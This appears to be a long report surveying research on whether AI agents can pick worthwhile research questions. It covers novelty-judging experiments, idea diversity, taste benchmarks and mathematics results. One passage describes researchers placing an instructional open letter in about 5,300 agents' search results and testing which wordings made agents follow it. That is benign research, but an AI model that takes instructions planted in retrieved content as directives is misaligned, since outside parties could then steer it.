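Most of the ideas in the two Stanford studies addressed more or less the same question of whether a new way of prompting beats the usual ones on some task, and reviewers never scored the question separately from the method. The high novelty scores for AI ideas are therefore probably mostly about methods. The low scores after execution also don't show that the AI picked bad problems, since a problem such as reducing social bias in language models is still worth working on if one prompt fails to solve it.

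### Giving agents the question

Another way to separate the question from the research done on it is to give an agent a fixed question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agent had six days for each question, $3,000 of model use and money for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

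One question was whether researchers can describe a language model's "persona" as a position in a space of character traits and control it by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build a detector that raises an alarm when a model that predicts from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. The agent's paper on personas scored 2 out of 6, a reject, and its paper on the detector scored 1, a strong reject. Both got 2 out of 4 for significance.

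The authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents had trouble deciding which hypotheses to pursue and what would count as a fair test. In the persona project, the agent had planned to explore three methods over about 42 hours. It got some encouraging results from the first, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. It then tested five traits that it had picked by hand without any principle. In the detector project, the agent considered six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, mostly because of small tests with artificial changes to the data. It had 110 hours left before the original deadline, but it never tried a fundamentally different approach.

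These are failures of judgement about what to test, and better prose wouldn't have fixed them. The agents also made mistakes in analysis and writing. The persona agent trained a model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait by counting typical words, which is close to circular. The detector agent concluded from a few failed signals that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both reviewers found the writing very hard to follow, even after people had asked the agents to make it more readable. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit.

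The agents did almost all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments, and produced a few findings that interested the authors. Earlier work had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. The persona agent found that training only on the style of such answers didn't have this effect, and its reviewer thought the finding was significant.

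There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on two rejections. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. The task also required a paper, so an agent whose approaches had all failed couldn't report that it had nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They published the reviews and most of the underlying material so that others can check their interpretation. When they repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the agent this time found a real dataset, but it again ran experiments too small to settle much and contributed nothing new.

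A larger study that doesn't depend on two sets of reviewers found a similar pattern at the proposal stage. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) uses checklists to compare AI-generated ideas with human papers. Even the closest idea for each paper fully matched only 42% of the items about the broad problem, compared with 16% for the research gap (what earlier work had left open) and 12% for the motivation and the method. Current systems seem to identify the right general problem more easily than the particular question a researcher would ask about it, although an idea that differs from the human paper could be just as good.

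### Newer models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote the AI ideas in both Stanford studies, dates from June 2024 and is far behind current models. The vague steps, the badly chosen datasets and the size of the drop in ratings after execution may well reflect its limits. Nobody seems to have repeated the full experiment with a 2026 model, including blind ratings before and after months of human work on the ideas.

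In a newer blind review by Zhong and colleagues, proposals from six AI models scored 20 points out of 100 lower than researchers' 2026 papers on expected success, but only 4 points lower on presentation. Four of the models were released in 2026, but most of the six were small, so stronger ones might do better.

AI research plans scored about as well as human ones in a physics study where experts supplied the questions. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, gave a researcher and three mid-2025 AI assistants the same title, background and goal for each of eight projects. Four reviewers scored the resulting one-page plans on clarity, methods, resources and feasibility, without being told who had written them. The human plans averaged 3.52 out of 5 and the AI plans 3.51. The blinding was only partly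 successful, because the reviewers correctly identified 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones. The scores show that these models could plan a short project about as well as a young researcher after experts had done the hard part of choosing it.

*Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems, mostly using models from late 2025, and included no human ideas. In more than 6,000 blind comparisons, 105 computer scientists chose between proposals that different systems had written from the same reading list. GPT-5.1 ranked first. DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, gained 177 Elo points inside the agent framework by Tang and colleagues, which corresponds to an expected score of about 73% against the model alone. The other four frameworks made it worse. A disappointing result for one AI system may therefore be due as much to the software around the model as to the model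 itself.

In the audit by thousands of scientists, AI ideas in social science got lower ratings for novelty and feasibility than those in any other field. Results from prompting research, where an experiment may need little more than a dataset and some computing, might not carry over to questions about schools or wages.

### What a rating can show in advance

Expert ratings have not become more reliable with newer models. Pairs of experts in Chen and colleagues' study agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time, compared with 56.1% in the 2024 study, though the two studies calculated agreement differently. But when Chen and colleagues recalculated their ranking of systems from random halves of the reviewers, it barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.98, because differences between individual reviewers largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons. Ratings of proposals can therefore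 show quite reliably which system's ideas experts tend to prefer, but they are a poor way to decide which of two particular ideas to fund.

Experts are also bad at predicting how a project will turn out. In the 2025 follow-up, scores before and after execution were mostly only weakly correlated. The AI ideas that most excited reviewers beforehand tended to excite them less afterwards. With 24 AI projects, that reversal could be due to chance, but there is no sign that early excitement was a useful guide to how a project would turn out.

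The later score also depends on the method, the researcher's skill and some luck, so it doesn't necessarily measure the worth of the question. A trial of lead test strips could find that they don't work and get a lukewarm review, even though the council badly needed to know. Before anyone tests a strip, an expert can judge whether the council would act on either answer, but only if the review form covers it. Chen and colleagues' form covered significance, and pairs of experts agreed on it 56.5% of the time.

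## Judging novelty, and how similar AI questions are to each other

Researchers can search the literature to check whether someone has already asked a question, but it contains many millions of papers, and two people can describe the same study in completely different words.

### How a novelty check works

Suppose an agent proposes that households photograph lead test strips with their phones and that software reads the colour from the pictures. A novelty check first splits this idea into a problem, a method and a claim. The problem is finding homes with lead in their water without sending every sample to a laboratory, the method is reading the strips with image software, and the claim is that this misses very few homes above the legal limit. The check then searches for papers on these parts, ranks them by how much they overlap with the idea, compares the idea with the closest ones and gives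 a verdict.

*Human-LLM Compound System for Scientific Ideation through Facet Recombination and Novelty Evaluation* (Radensky, Shahid and colleagues, 2024) describes a novelty check. Roughly, it collects candidate papers, has a language model reorder them by how many parts they share with the idea, and passes the top ten to a model that labels the idea "novel" or "not novel". If the label is "not novel", the check suggests three alternatives, each of which changes one part of the idea.

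Whether an idea is judged novel depends heavily on what counts as a difference. Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025), in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*, call an idea novel if its purpose, mechanism or evaluation differs from that of every retrieved paper, or if it combines these in a unique way or applies them in a new domain. This standard is generous enough that repeating a household study of test strips in schools might pass, even if nobody expects the strips to work differently there. The check agreed with experts on 81% of 32 ideas that its developers had held back for testing, according to *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* With so few ideas, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 91%.

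A check can wrongly pass the phone idea in two ways. The first is by missing prior work, which a better search would fix. Suppose a chemist published the same study ten years ago as "Colorimetric detection of Pb²⁺ in potable water by handheld imaging". A search for "lead", "strip", "household" and "phone" may miss it because the title contains none of those words. The check would then compare the idea with ten less relevant papers and find nothing like it.

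But suppose the search does find the chemist's paper, and the agent has called its own idea "participatory plumbic surveillance through distributed visual sensing". A judge that takes this description at face value may conclude that the idea is new, even though the chemist already had it. More searching won't fix this mistake, because the judge already has the right paper.

*AlphaIdeaBench* (2026), a benchmark for idea generators, has a scoring guide meant to catch relabelling. It rates the novelty of the problem and the method separately, and a "cosmetic re-framing" of an existing problem gets only 2 out of 5. Separate scores are useful here because reading test strips with a phone could be a new method, but which homes have lead in their water is a very old question.

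Human reviewers miss copied ideas too. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, gave 13 experts 50 AI-generated research documents and asked them to look for the sources instead of rating the ideas. The experts concluded that 24% of the documents paraphrased or borrowed heavily from existing work without credit. Automated plagiarism detectors did badly at detecting these cases, and some of the copied ideas had already passed several rounds of filtering and expert review.

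Gupta and Pruthi generated proposals with the public code from the 2024 Stanford study, so the reviewers in that study may have given some of their high novelty ratings to ideas whose sources they didn't recognise. An equally thorough search would probably find sources for some human proposals too, so the 24% doesn't show how much worse AI does than people.

### Six AI judges and the wording of a question

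Most research agents rely on an AI judge to assess novelty, and their developers have barely tested that judge. The larger test sets mostly contain ideas from human papers. In *Is this Idea Novel?*, for example, Schopf and Färber (2026) collected 1,381 ideas along with experts' verdicts on their novelty. But an agent needs a judge for machine-written ideas, and one that does well on human ideas may not do well on those.

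*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026), a study from Ai2 and several universities, tested judges on both. The team started with submissions to ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference that publishes its reviews. A language model picked out the sentences in which reviewers affirmed or disputed a paper's originality, and a person who checked 50 of these agreed with 47. The team kept only the clearest cases. The conference had accepted 154 of these papers with ratings in the top tenth of their area, and most of their reviewers praised the originality while none disputed it. It had rejected the other 145 with ratings in the bottom tenth, and most of their reviewers disputed the originality while none praised it.

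Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the machine-written ideas after being given the name of a research area and told to propose something novel, with no access to the literature. Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that each of these 154 ideas was less novel than the highly rated human paper it was paired with. To check this, they had a computer science professor compare 30 pairs without knowing who wrote what. The best AI judge had got 25 of these pairs wrong, but the professor preferred the human paper in all 30.

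Six language models acted as judges, all trained on data from before the submission deadline. They saw only abstracts, with the experimental results taken out. Each judge compared every pair six times, three times in each order, and the idea it chose more often won. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts, with half credit for a tie:

| Judge | Two human ideas, detailed criteria | Human and AI idea, detailed criteria | Human and AI idea, "Which was judged novel?" | Human and AI idea, "Which is novel?" |
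|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.2 | 57.1 | 66.2 | 44.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81.5 | 72.1 | 95.5 | 77.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.8 | 88.0 | 100.0 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 87.0 | 66.6 | 82.5 | 60.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.4 | 77.3 | 84.4 | 78.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.4 | 80.5 | 94.8 | 45.8 |

When both ideas in a pair were written by humans, the judges were right 80% to 87% of the time. Most pairs that an agent has to compare will be much closer than these, which came from opposite ends of the conference's ranking. Five of the six judges did worse when one of the ideas was machine-written.

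GPT-5.4's accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the question. When it was told that conference reviewers had found one of the two ideas novel, and was asked which, it was right 95% of the time. When it was asked only which idea was novel, it was right 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The change in wording changed its verdict on 56% of the pairs. That would be a serious problem even if the professor and the reviewers were wrong about every idea, because two different verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

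Perhaps mentioning reviewers leads a model to choose the idea that resembles a real conference paper, which in these pairs is always the human one. Sternlicht and colleagues rewrote all the ideas in a common format to remove differences in style, and the same shifts appeared, so style alone doesn't explain the shifts.

The judges often overrated combinations of familiar methods. The detailed criteria include a warning that a haphazard string of common methods isn't novel. Deleting this warning lowered every judge's accuracy by 5 to 13 points on pairs that included a machine-written idea, but made little difference on pairs of human ideas. This suggests that machine-written ideas are often such combinations, and that judges overrate them when the prompt lacks the warning.

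Giving the judges five abstracts of related papers per idea raised accuracy for some judges and did nothing for others. Sternlicht and colleagues looked at ten cases where the extra reading turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In one of them, the judge had rightly accepted an idea that joined two concepts. After reading one paper on each concept, it dismissed the idea as a direct combination of existing ingredients. One judge made the opposite mistake. It had recognised an idea as a mixture of known components, but then called it novel because none of the five abstracts contained the whole mixture.

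A stronger search didn't solve the problem either. GPT-5.6 Sol could search the web an unlimited number of times before deciding whether a single idea was novel. It scored 0.78 on macro-F1, which weights performance on novel and unoriginal ideas equally and has a maximum of 1. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model that was given five abstracts, scored 0.89 at a tenth of the cost. The searches excluded everything published after 1 March 2025, more than six months before the submission deadline, so that judges wouldn't find an early version of the paper they were judging. Human reviewers could have known about work from those months, so searching may be somewhat more useful than these results suggest.

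Sternlicht and colleagues also tested two tools built to check novelty, one by Shahid and colleagues and one in the AI Scientist. The cheapest plain prompt beat both by 8 to 29 points and cost up to 32 times less. Four of the six researchers on Sternlicht's team had helped build the Shahid tool, so they had little reason to want this result.

This also affects many published comparisons between idea generators. Sternlicht and colleagues had judges compare ideas from a stronger and a weaker model of the same family. Changing only the prompt reversed between a quarter and a third of the verdicts on average and moved the stronger model's share of wins by up to 29 percentage points. A developer who tries a few prompts and keeps the one that seems best could report a large gain in novelty that comes entirely from the prompt.

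### Many ideas from the same area

Even a perfect novelty check would miss it if a thousand agents all proposed nearly the same new question. Fujimura's agent used the same kind of satellite data in four of its five studies, which is a small hint of this problem. A much larger study measured this similarity directly.

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas across 12 fields, from medicine to sociology. They combined five methods of generating ideas, ranging from a single prompt to a version of Co-Scientist, with five language models. In each run, they supplied five related papers and asked for something novel. Every method except the single prompt could search for more papers, but only ones that existed when the starting papers came out.

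To measure how similar ideas are, Tang and Yang used an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers $e$ so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The cosine distance between two lists is 0 when they point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The breadth of $n$ ideas in an area is the average distance over all pairs:

$$B=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\bigr)$$

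Three ideas at distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 from one another have a breadth of 0.5. Tang and Yang also measured how far each idea lies from the average of its five starting papers. For comparison, they used later human papers that cite at least one of the five. Two further measures concern what happened next in the field:

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth within a research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
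| Distance from the starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Citation score | 0.387 | 0.492 |

The AI ideas are 7.5% less broad than the human papers. The difference is modest, but it appears with every model and every system, and in every field except mathematics. Some of it may come from wording, since texts by one model in one template tend to resemble each other. But even ideas from different models in the same area were closer together than the human papers, at an average distance of 0.570. GPT-5.4, the only leading commercial model in the study, had the narrowest range, at 0.518. The other four were fairly small open models, so the study provides little evidence about how the best models of late 2026 behave.

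The gap in distance is larger, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because an agent had to start from all five papers, while a human paper counted as follow-on work if it cited just one of them, perhaps in passing. This difference alone would probably put the human papers further away, even if the agents had the same tendency to depart from their sources. The search tool seemed to help. Ideas from the single prompt, which couldn't search, stayed closest to the starting papers, at 0.265, while those from a system called Agent Laboratory got as far as 0.382.

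The keyword and citation results are harder to interpret. An idea that misses next year's popular topics may be dull or unusually original. AI ideas have no citations, so Tang and Yang gave each one the average citation score of the 20 most similar human papers. When they tested this method on human papers, its scores correlated only weakly (0.155) with the papers' real citations. The method therefore provides very little information about any single idea. The citation gap also disappeared for GPT-5.4.

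The analysis most relevant to the choice of questions used a language model to separate each idea into a research question and one or more methods, and to compare both with the five starting papers. It found that 90.4% of the ideas had a method that none of the five papers used, but only 10.5% had a new question. Agents mostly took a question they had just read about and proposed another way of answering it. In the drinking-water case, an agent would read five papers on whether test strips detect lead and propose another way to read the strip, even though nobody has asked whether families who get a bad result stop drinking the water.

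"New" here only means absent from five papers, so the share of questions that nobody had ever asked must be lower than 10.5%. But human researchers also spend much of their time on new methods for old problems, and the analysis has no comparable figure for human papers. New questions were considerably more common in sociology and business than in the natural sciences and engineering. Tang and Yang attribute this to new social and commercial developments that raise new problems.

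### Do agents do better on familiar topics?

An agent might have a good reason to stay close to existing work if it does its best research there. *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026) looked for this pattern in economics, using papers from APE, a tournament in which an AI judge compares machine-written policy papers with one another and with published human ones.

Zampa measured how crowded the literature around each paper is. An embedding model placed the paper's abstract among 1.67 million economics abstracts published since 2000 and found the 100 most similar. If $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between paper $i$ and neighbour $j$, the density around the paper is

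$$S_i(\tau)=\frac{1}{100}\sum_{j}\exp\!\left(\frac{s_{ij}-1}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\tau$ sets how quickly a neighbour's contribution fades with distance. With $\tau$ at 0.1, an abstract with a similarity of 0.9 adds 0.37 to the sum, and one with a similarity of 0.7 adds only 0.05. A paper on minimum wages and employment would probably have a high density, and one on the pricing of beekeeping insurance a low one. Zampa then expressed the densities in standard deviations, so that papers could be compared on a common scale.

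The sample had 981 AI papers and 41 human papers, but the main analysis excluded 53 AI papers that had no recorded matches. Among the remaining 928, a density one standard deviation higher was associated with 45 more Elo points (95% confidence interval 7 to 83). This advantage is small, since a 45-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 56% against an otherwise equal opponent. Zampa tried six values of $\tau$, and the estimate ranged from 33 to 95 points. For the human papers, it was only 11 points, with an interval from −34 to 56.

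Zampa favours the explanation that agents write better papers on topics where they have more examples to learn from. But the scores come from an AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which may simply give higher scores to papers on familiar topics. Zampa replies that a judge with this bias should also favour human papers on familiar topics, and this one doesn't seem to.

That reply is weaker than it looks, because 41 papers are too few to rule out an effect as large for human papers as for AI papers. The interval for human papers includes 45. Zampa also used a more cautious rating, which subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. On that rating, the difference between AI and human papers was statistically significant when Zampa analysed all the papers together. But when Zampa analysed the two groups separately, the effects were 1.20 points for AI papers and 0.27 for human ones, a difference that could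 easily be chance. The human papers also come from leading journals, which are very unlikely to have published a weak paper on an obscure topic.

The judge is instructed to reward novel questions that challenge conventional wisdom, which should, if anything, favour papers in less crowded areas. This is slight evidence against the judge being biased, but the previous results show that a judge told to value novelty doesn't necessarily recognise it. Zampa suggests having people rate the same papers, which would distinguish between the two explanations much better than more analysis of the existing scores.

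### Agents that choose the same project

Agents might avoid repeating each other's work if they could see it. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment along these lines, in which 936 agents run by 35 laboratories spent twelve weeks sharing a preprint server and chat rooms, reviewed each other's studies and founded a journal. The agents were fairly good at finding errors but produced few new ideas, and Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports the same overall result. However, people had set the agents' research topics, and most of the experiments used small language models, so the agents weren't entirely free to be original.

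Many copies of a model looking for the best project in a field will probably agree on which one it is, which is a problem if they can't see each other. *Dear autonomous researcher* (Fantl, 2026) reports on experiments at Averroes Labs in which 120 agents running on leading models each chose their own AI safety project. Their choices were as crowded as if they had spread evenly over about 60 projects, in which case about 119 of the 7,140 possible pairs of agents would share a project.

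As a remedy, Averroes Labs proposes instructions for choosing a question partly at random. The agent divides its field into five to ten options and lists two or three example projects under each. It weights each option by how much promising work it contains, then draws one with a real random number generator, because language models are bad at making random choices unaided. It repeats this within the chosen option until it reaches a single question it can test.

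For example, suppose every agent gives the same favourite a weight of 0.4 at each of three levels. If they always choose the favourite, they all end up on the same project, but if they draw at random using the weights, only 6.4% of them reach that project on average. Agents can still avoid bad projects by giving them low weights.

With the random draw, the 120 agents were as spread out as if each had picked at random, with equal chances, from about 890 projects. At that spread, only about 8 pairs of agents would share a project. The instructions greatly reduced duplication, and the random draw was responsible, since agents that listed the options and picked their favourite weren't clearly more spread out than agents without any help.

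The draw sometimes gives an agent a project that it considers worse than its first choice, and Averroes Labs couldn't measure how much value is lost this way. If agents have good judgement, some value is lost, although a slightly worse project may still be worth more than the tenth copy of the best one. If their judgement is poor, the loss is smaller, but the draw also can't supply a good question that no agent listed.

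Agents also have to follow the instructions. Averroes Labs put them in an open letter, inserted a link into the search results of about 5,300 agents, and tried around 50 versions. With one title, 4 of 20 agents running on GPT-6 Astra used the method, and 15 of 16 did when the title was closer to what they were searching for. Phrasing the advice as an order made agents skip it. Among agents reviewing literature, none of the 221 running on OpenAI models opened the letter, and only 18 of the 70 running on Claude Opus followed the method. Someone who runs many agents would do better to put the instructions in the agents' prompts than to rely on agents finding the letter.

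## Judging theoretical significance

A novelty check can show at best that nobody has asked a question before, perhaps because nobody would learn much from the answer. Judging theoretical significance requires estimating how much a field would learn from the answer before anyone knows it.

### What a judge has to estimate

The judge needs to know which beliefs the answer could change. AutoDiscovery computes Bayesian surprise after it has run a test, but someone choosing a question can average the surprise over the possible answers $x$, weighting each by its probability:

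$$\sum_x P(x)\sum_h P(h\mid x)\,\log_2\frac{P(h\mid x)}{P(h)}$$

If physicists give two theories equal chances, an experiment that is certain to show which one is right yields one bit of information. If they are already 99% sure of one theory, the same experiment yields only about 0.08 bits on average, even though the unlikely result would be very surprising.

The formula gives a bit of information about dentists in Lyon the same value as a bit about the proton, so the judge also has to estimate how much other work depends on the belief. In The Star's *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026), Mohammed Abouzaid explains that mathematicians tend to judge a result by the new questions it raises. They can be disappointed when a conjecture is settled in a way that leaves nothing further to investigate.

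The question might also be impossible to answer with current methods. If the experiment on the two theories has only a one in ten chance of producing a readable result, its expected value drops from one bit to a tenth of a bit. Experts also find that chance hard to estimate. In Epoch AI's *AI can now do math. But can it ask good questions?*, the number theorist Ken Ono says it is very difficult to predict which problems will be hard for an AI.

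When experts rate an idea, they usually combine all this, and perhaps other concerns, into one impression. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports on 6,749 scientists who rated AI ideas derived from their own papers. They valued an idea's probability of being true more than its novelty, and preferred ideas that resembled their own. These preferences make sense for someone who needs a project to succeed, but confirming what everyone already believes changes very few beliefs. An AI judge that matched these scientists perfectly would share their preference for safe ideas. The AI judges that Evans describes agreed with them only weakly.

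### Predicting which proposal a researcher prefers

TASTE, Baig and colleagues' test of judgement in AI safety, consists of pairs of research proposals. It started from 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Claude Opus 4.6 read them and inferred what questions might have prompted them. One was why defences against malicious instructions score well in tests but fail in real use, and what research would help. The model then wrote 80 proposals for each question, and several rounds of filtering left three for each of 45 questions.

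One of these filters favoured proposals that resembled the 93 human ones. Baig and colleagues think this improved the proposals but acknowledge that it made them less novel. The filter would probably have removed very unusual proposals, so TASTE mostly tests whether a judge can rank competent variations on existing safety research.

Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience gave each proposal an overall mark from 1, a typical idea from a language model, to 5, an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. They also marked the question and the approach separately, but the benchmark uses only the overall mark, which the instructions describe as roughly the average of the two. A clever approach can therefore make up for a dull question here too.

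Four researchers read each set of three proposals. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their marks. In the first round, they had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each. A commenter on the forum post by Baig and colleagues objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

To see whether the marks meant anything, Baig and colleagues checked how often a researcher's preferences matched those of the two researchers in the other pair:

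| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion didn't bring the two pairs closer together overall. Agreement rose only where a researcher felt strongly confident, which was less than a fifth of the comparisons. That rise, from 59% to 68%, is based on about 70 comparisons at each stage, so part of it may be due to chance.

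The recorded discussions help explain why agreement was so low. In 17% of disagreements, a researcher had misread the proposal, which careful reading can fix, and in 9% a researcher didn't know about earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases, and careful readers can still differ on these. A further 21% came from different views on how to weigh importance, novelty and the chance of success.

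Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if the same researcher had rated both with strong confidence after discussion and the ratings differed by at least two points. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs covering 50 proposals. They estimate that other researchers agree with the original rater's preference 77% of the time.

They then gave the pairs to 19 models, all released by July 2026, with the same instructions the researchers had received. Claude Fable 5 did best, at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59% and Grok 4.5 at 58%. Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, got 56%, while the much stronger Opus 5 got 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol got 48%.

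With 92 pairs, most of these differences mean very little. If 19 people tossed a coin for every pair, the best of them would score about 60% on average. The evidence that Fable 5 has real skill is somewhat better, because its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and rose by the same amount when it scored one proposal at a time.

Fable 5 did worse when both proposals answered the same question. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, according to the blog post by Baig and colleagues. This implies that it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. The instructions said to ignore how well a proposal answered the question, but models often gave this as their reason on the same-question pairs, and hiding the question from them raised their accuracy on those pairs by 17 points. A research agent that works for the water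 council could make the same mistake by choosing the question that best fits the wording of the request over one whose answer matters more.

### What the filter does to the comparison

The gap between 77% and 60% applies only to pairs on which at least one experienced researcher saw a large difference and felt sure of it, so it doesn't measure the gap between human and machine judgement in general. Baig and colleagues had to filter the pairs because the researchers had agreed with each other only 53% of the time, and a model that guessed would have done almost as well as a human colleague. On closer pairs, another expert may do little better than chance.

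The human figure is also less certain than it looks. Baig and colleagues chose their filtering rules partly by checking which ones raised agreement, then estimated agreement on the same data, which tends to inflate the estimate. When they varied which pairs the limit on repeated proposals removed, the estimate ranged from 70% to 82%. It was also about 70% on the 52 pairs that don't involve the four most frequent proposals. Fable 5 scored 62% on those pairs, so the gap there is only about 8 points. However, the human estimate was 83% on the 50 pairs that another researcher had scored in full.

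One researcher supplied about 40% of the preferred choices, and two supplied about 70%, so a model could lose points for good judgement that differs from theirs. This can't fully explain the model's errors, though, because Fable 5 still scored only 64% on the 63 pairs where most of the other researchers' scores also supported the preferred choice.

As with novelty, the wording of the task affects the results. In the main test, the models had to predict what a particular researcher preferred. When Baig and colleagues asked for the model's own judgement instead, Opus 5's score rose from 51% to 62%, while Sonnet 5's fell from 52% to 46%. Showing the models examples of past ratings also had mixed effects. Kimi K3 improved to 66%, but Opus 5 dropped to 41%. The models' written reasons suggest that they often used the examples to find shortcuts, such as which techniques a researcher liked. A model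 that does this might predict a researcher's ratings fairly well without learning which questions are important.

### Good designs for weaker questions

TASTE can't show whether a model fails because it misjudges the question or the approach. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, had graders judge the two separately. For their test, SnyderBench, 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, proposed studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each model made 15 attempts, after reading summaries of 22 papers by the political economist James Snyder. The models produced over 260 usable proposals.

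Graders then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. Some graders were AI models and others were doctoral candidates in American politics who didn't know Snyder's work well. They judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly and which proposal, assuming nobody knew the answers yet, would teach them more about an important question or mechanism in American politics.

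The models have become much better at research design. GPT-4 beat Snyder's published designs only 9% of the time. Early models tended to propose comparing states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, although such states usually differ in many other ways. The models released in 2026 propose using natural experiments, where something close to chance decides who is affected, such as an election won by a handful of votes. Almost all of these newer models did better than Snyder's published designs.

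The models mostly lost on the value of the question, but both this result and the one on design need some adjustment. Hall and Myers picked Snyder's papers from a long career, knowing which ones other researchers had cited, while the models' entries included nearly everything they wrote. This makes it harder for the models to win on questions. But they have an advantage on design, because Snyder had to carry out his studies with records that existed, while a proposal can assume that a state kept good records in 1954. In the Stanford follow-up study, AI ideas lost their lead once people tried to carry them out, and something similar could happen here.

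The human graders also didn't consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers wonder whether question quality in political science is a meaningful concept at all. But if the grades were pure noise, each side would have won about half the time, and the models mostly lost. The graders may share a preference too weak to show in how often they agree. Suppose two graders each prefer Snyder's question in 60% of pairs, independently of each other. They would agree on only 52% of pairs, close to the 50% expected from guessing, yet Snyder would win clearly over hundreds of comparisons. The AI graders, which may be more consistent than the human ones, may also account for much of the loss.

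Hall and Myers also suggest that a good question might be a "relational good", something people value because a person made it. This could well describe how a discipline treats its famous members, but it explains these results poorly because the graders didn't know who had written each question. Unless their style gave them away, the models lost because of the content of their questions.

### Experiments on a problem someone else chose

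The most impressive result on research taste comes from Jaffe and Sherburn, who gave 20 models eight problems in AI development, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. They measure taste by how much computing a model needs to reach a given score:

$$\text{compute multiplier}=\frac{\text{computing time the expert needs}}{\text{computing time the model needs}}$$

If an expert needs 40 hours on a graphics processor to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts.

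The human baseline was strong. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, paid them to study the subject for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and used only the best human attempt on each problem. The experts could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores, regardless of speed, have doubled only about every 15 months. Recent models have therefore mainly become faster at finding good solutions.

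Hall and Myers's claim that this result shows AI's ability to direct its own research now exceeds that of human experts is too broad, because in all eight problems someone had already decided what was worth improving and written a program to score it. After each experiment, the model got its new score, usually within hours, and could change direction. Someone choosing a research question gets no such score. If a lead test strip gives too many false alarms, a model with good experimental taste might quickly find a way to halve them. But the score would not reveal that families who get a true alarm keep drinking the water, or that the council should have asked about that instead.

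The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested may have done so badly at similar work because they had no program to check whether they were getting closer to an answer. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that they designed their problems to be easy to check, with quick feedback. A high multiplier is therefore good evidence only about research with a clear target.

### Problems that mathematicians had already chosen

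AI's results in mathematics might seem to refute the idea that it has poor judgement about what matters. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing open problems (*Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*). On 6 October, it announced a much larger release of results (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*), which contained 722 papers according to Palazzolo's *How OpenAI Beat Math*.

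Many of these results are significant, but the model didn't need to work out that Navier–Stokes was important. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for a solution in 2000, and mathematicians had cared about the equations for much longer. A long-standing open problem has already gone through a kind of selection, because people keep returning to it and other work comes to depend on the answer. OpenAI also deliberately chose such problems. For an earlier release in August, it set a version of its Astra model to work on ten problems whose main result had seen no progress for at least a decade (Willison, 2026). Willison points out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had tried without success.

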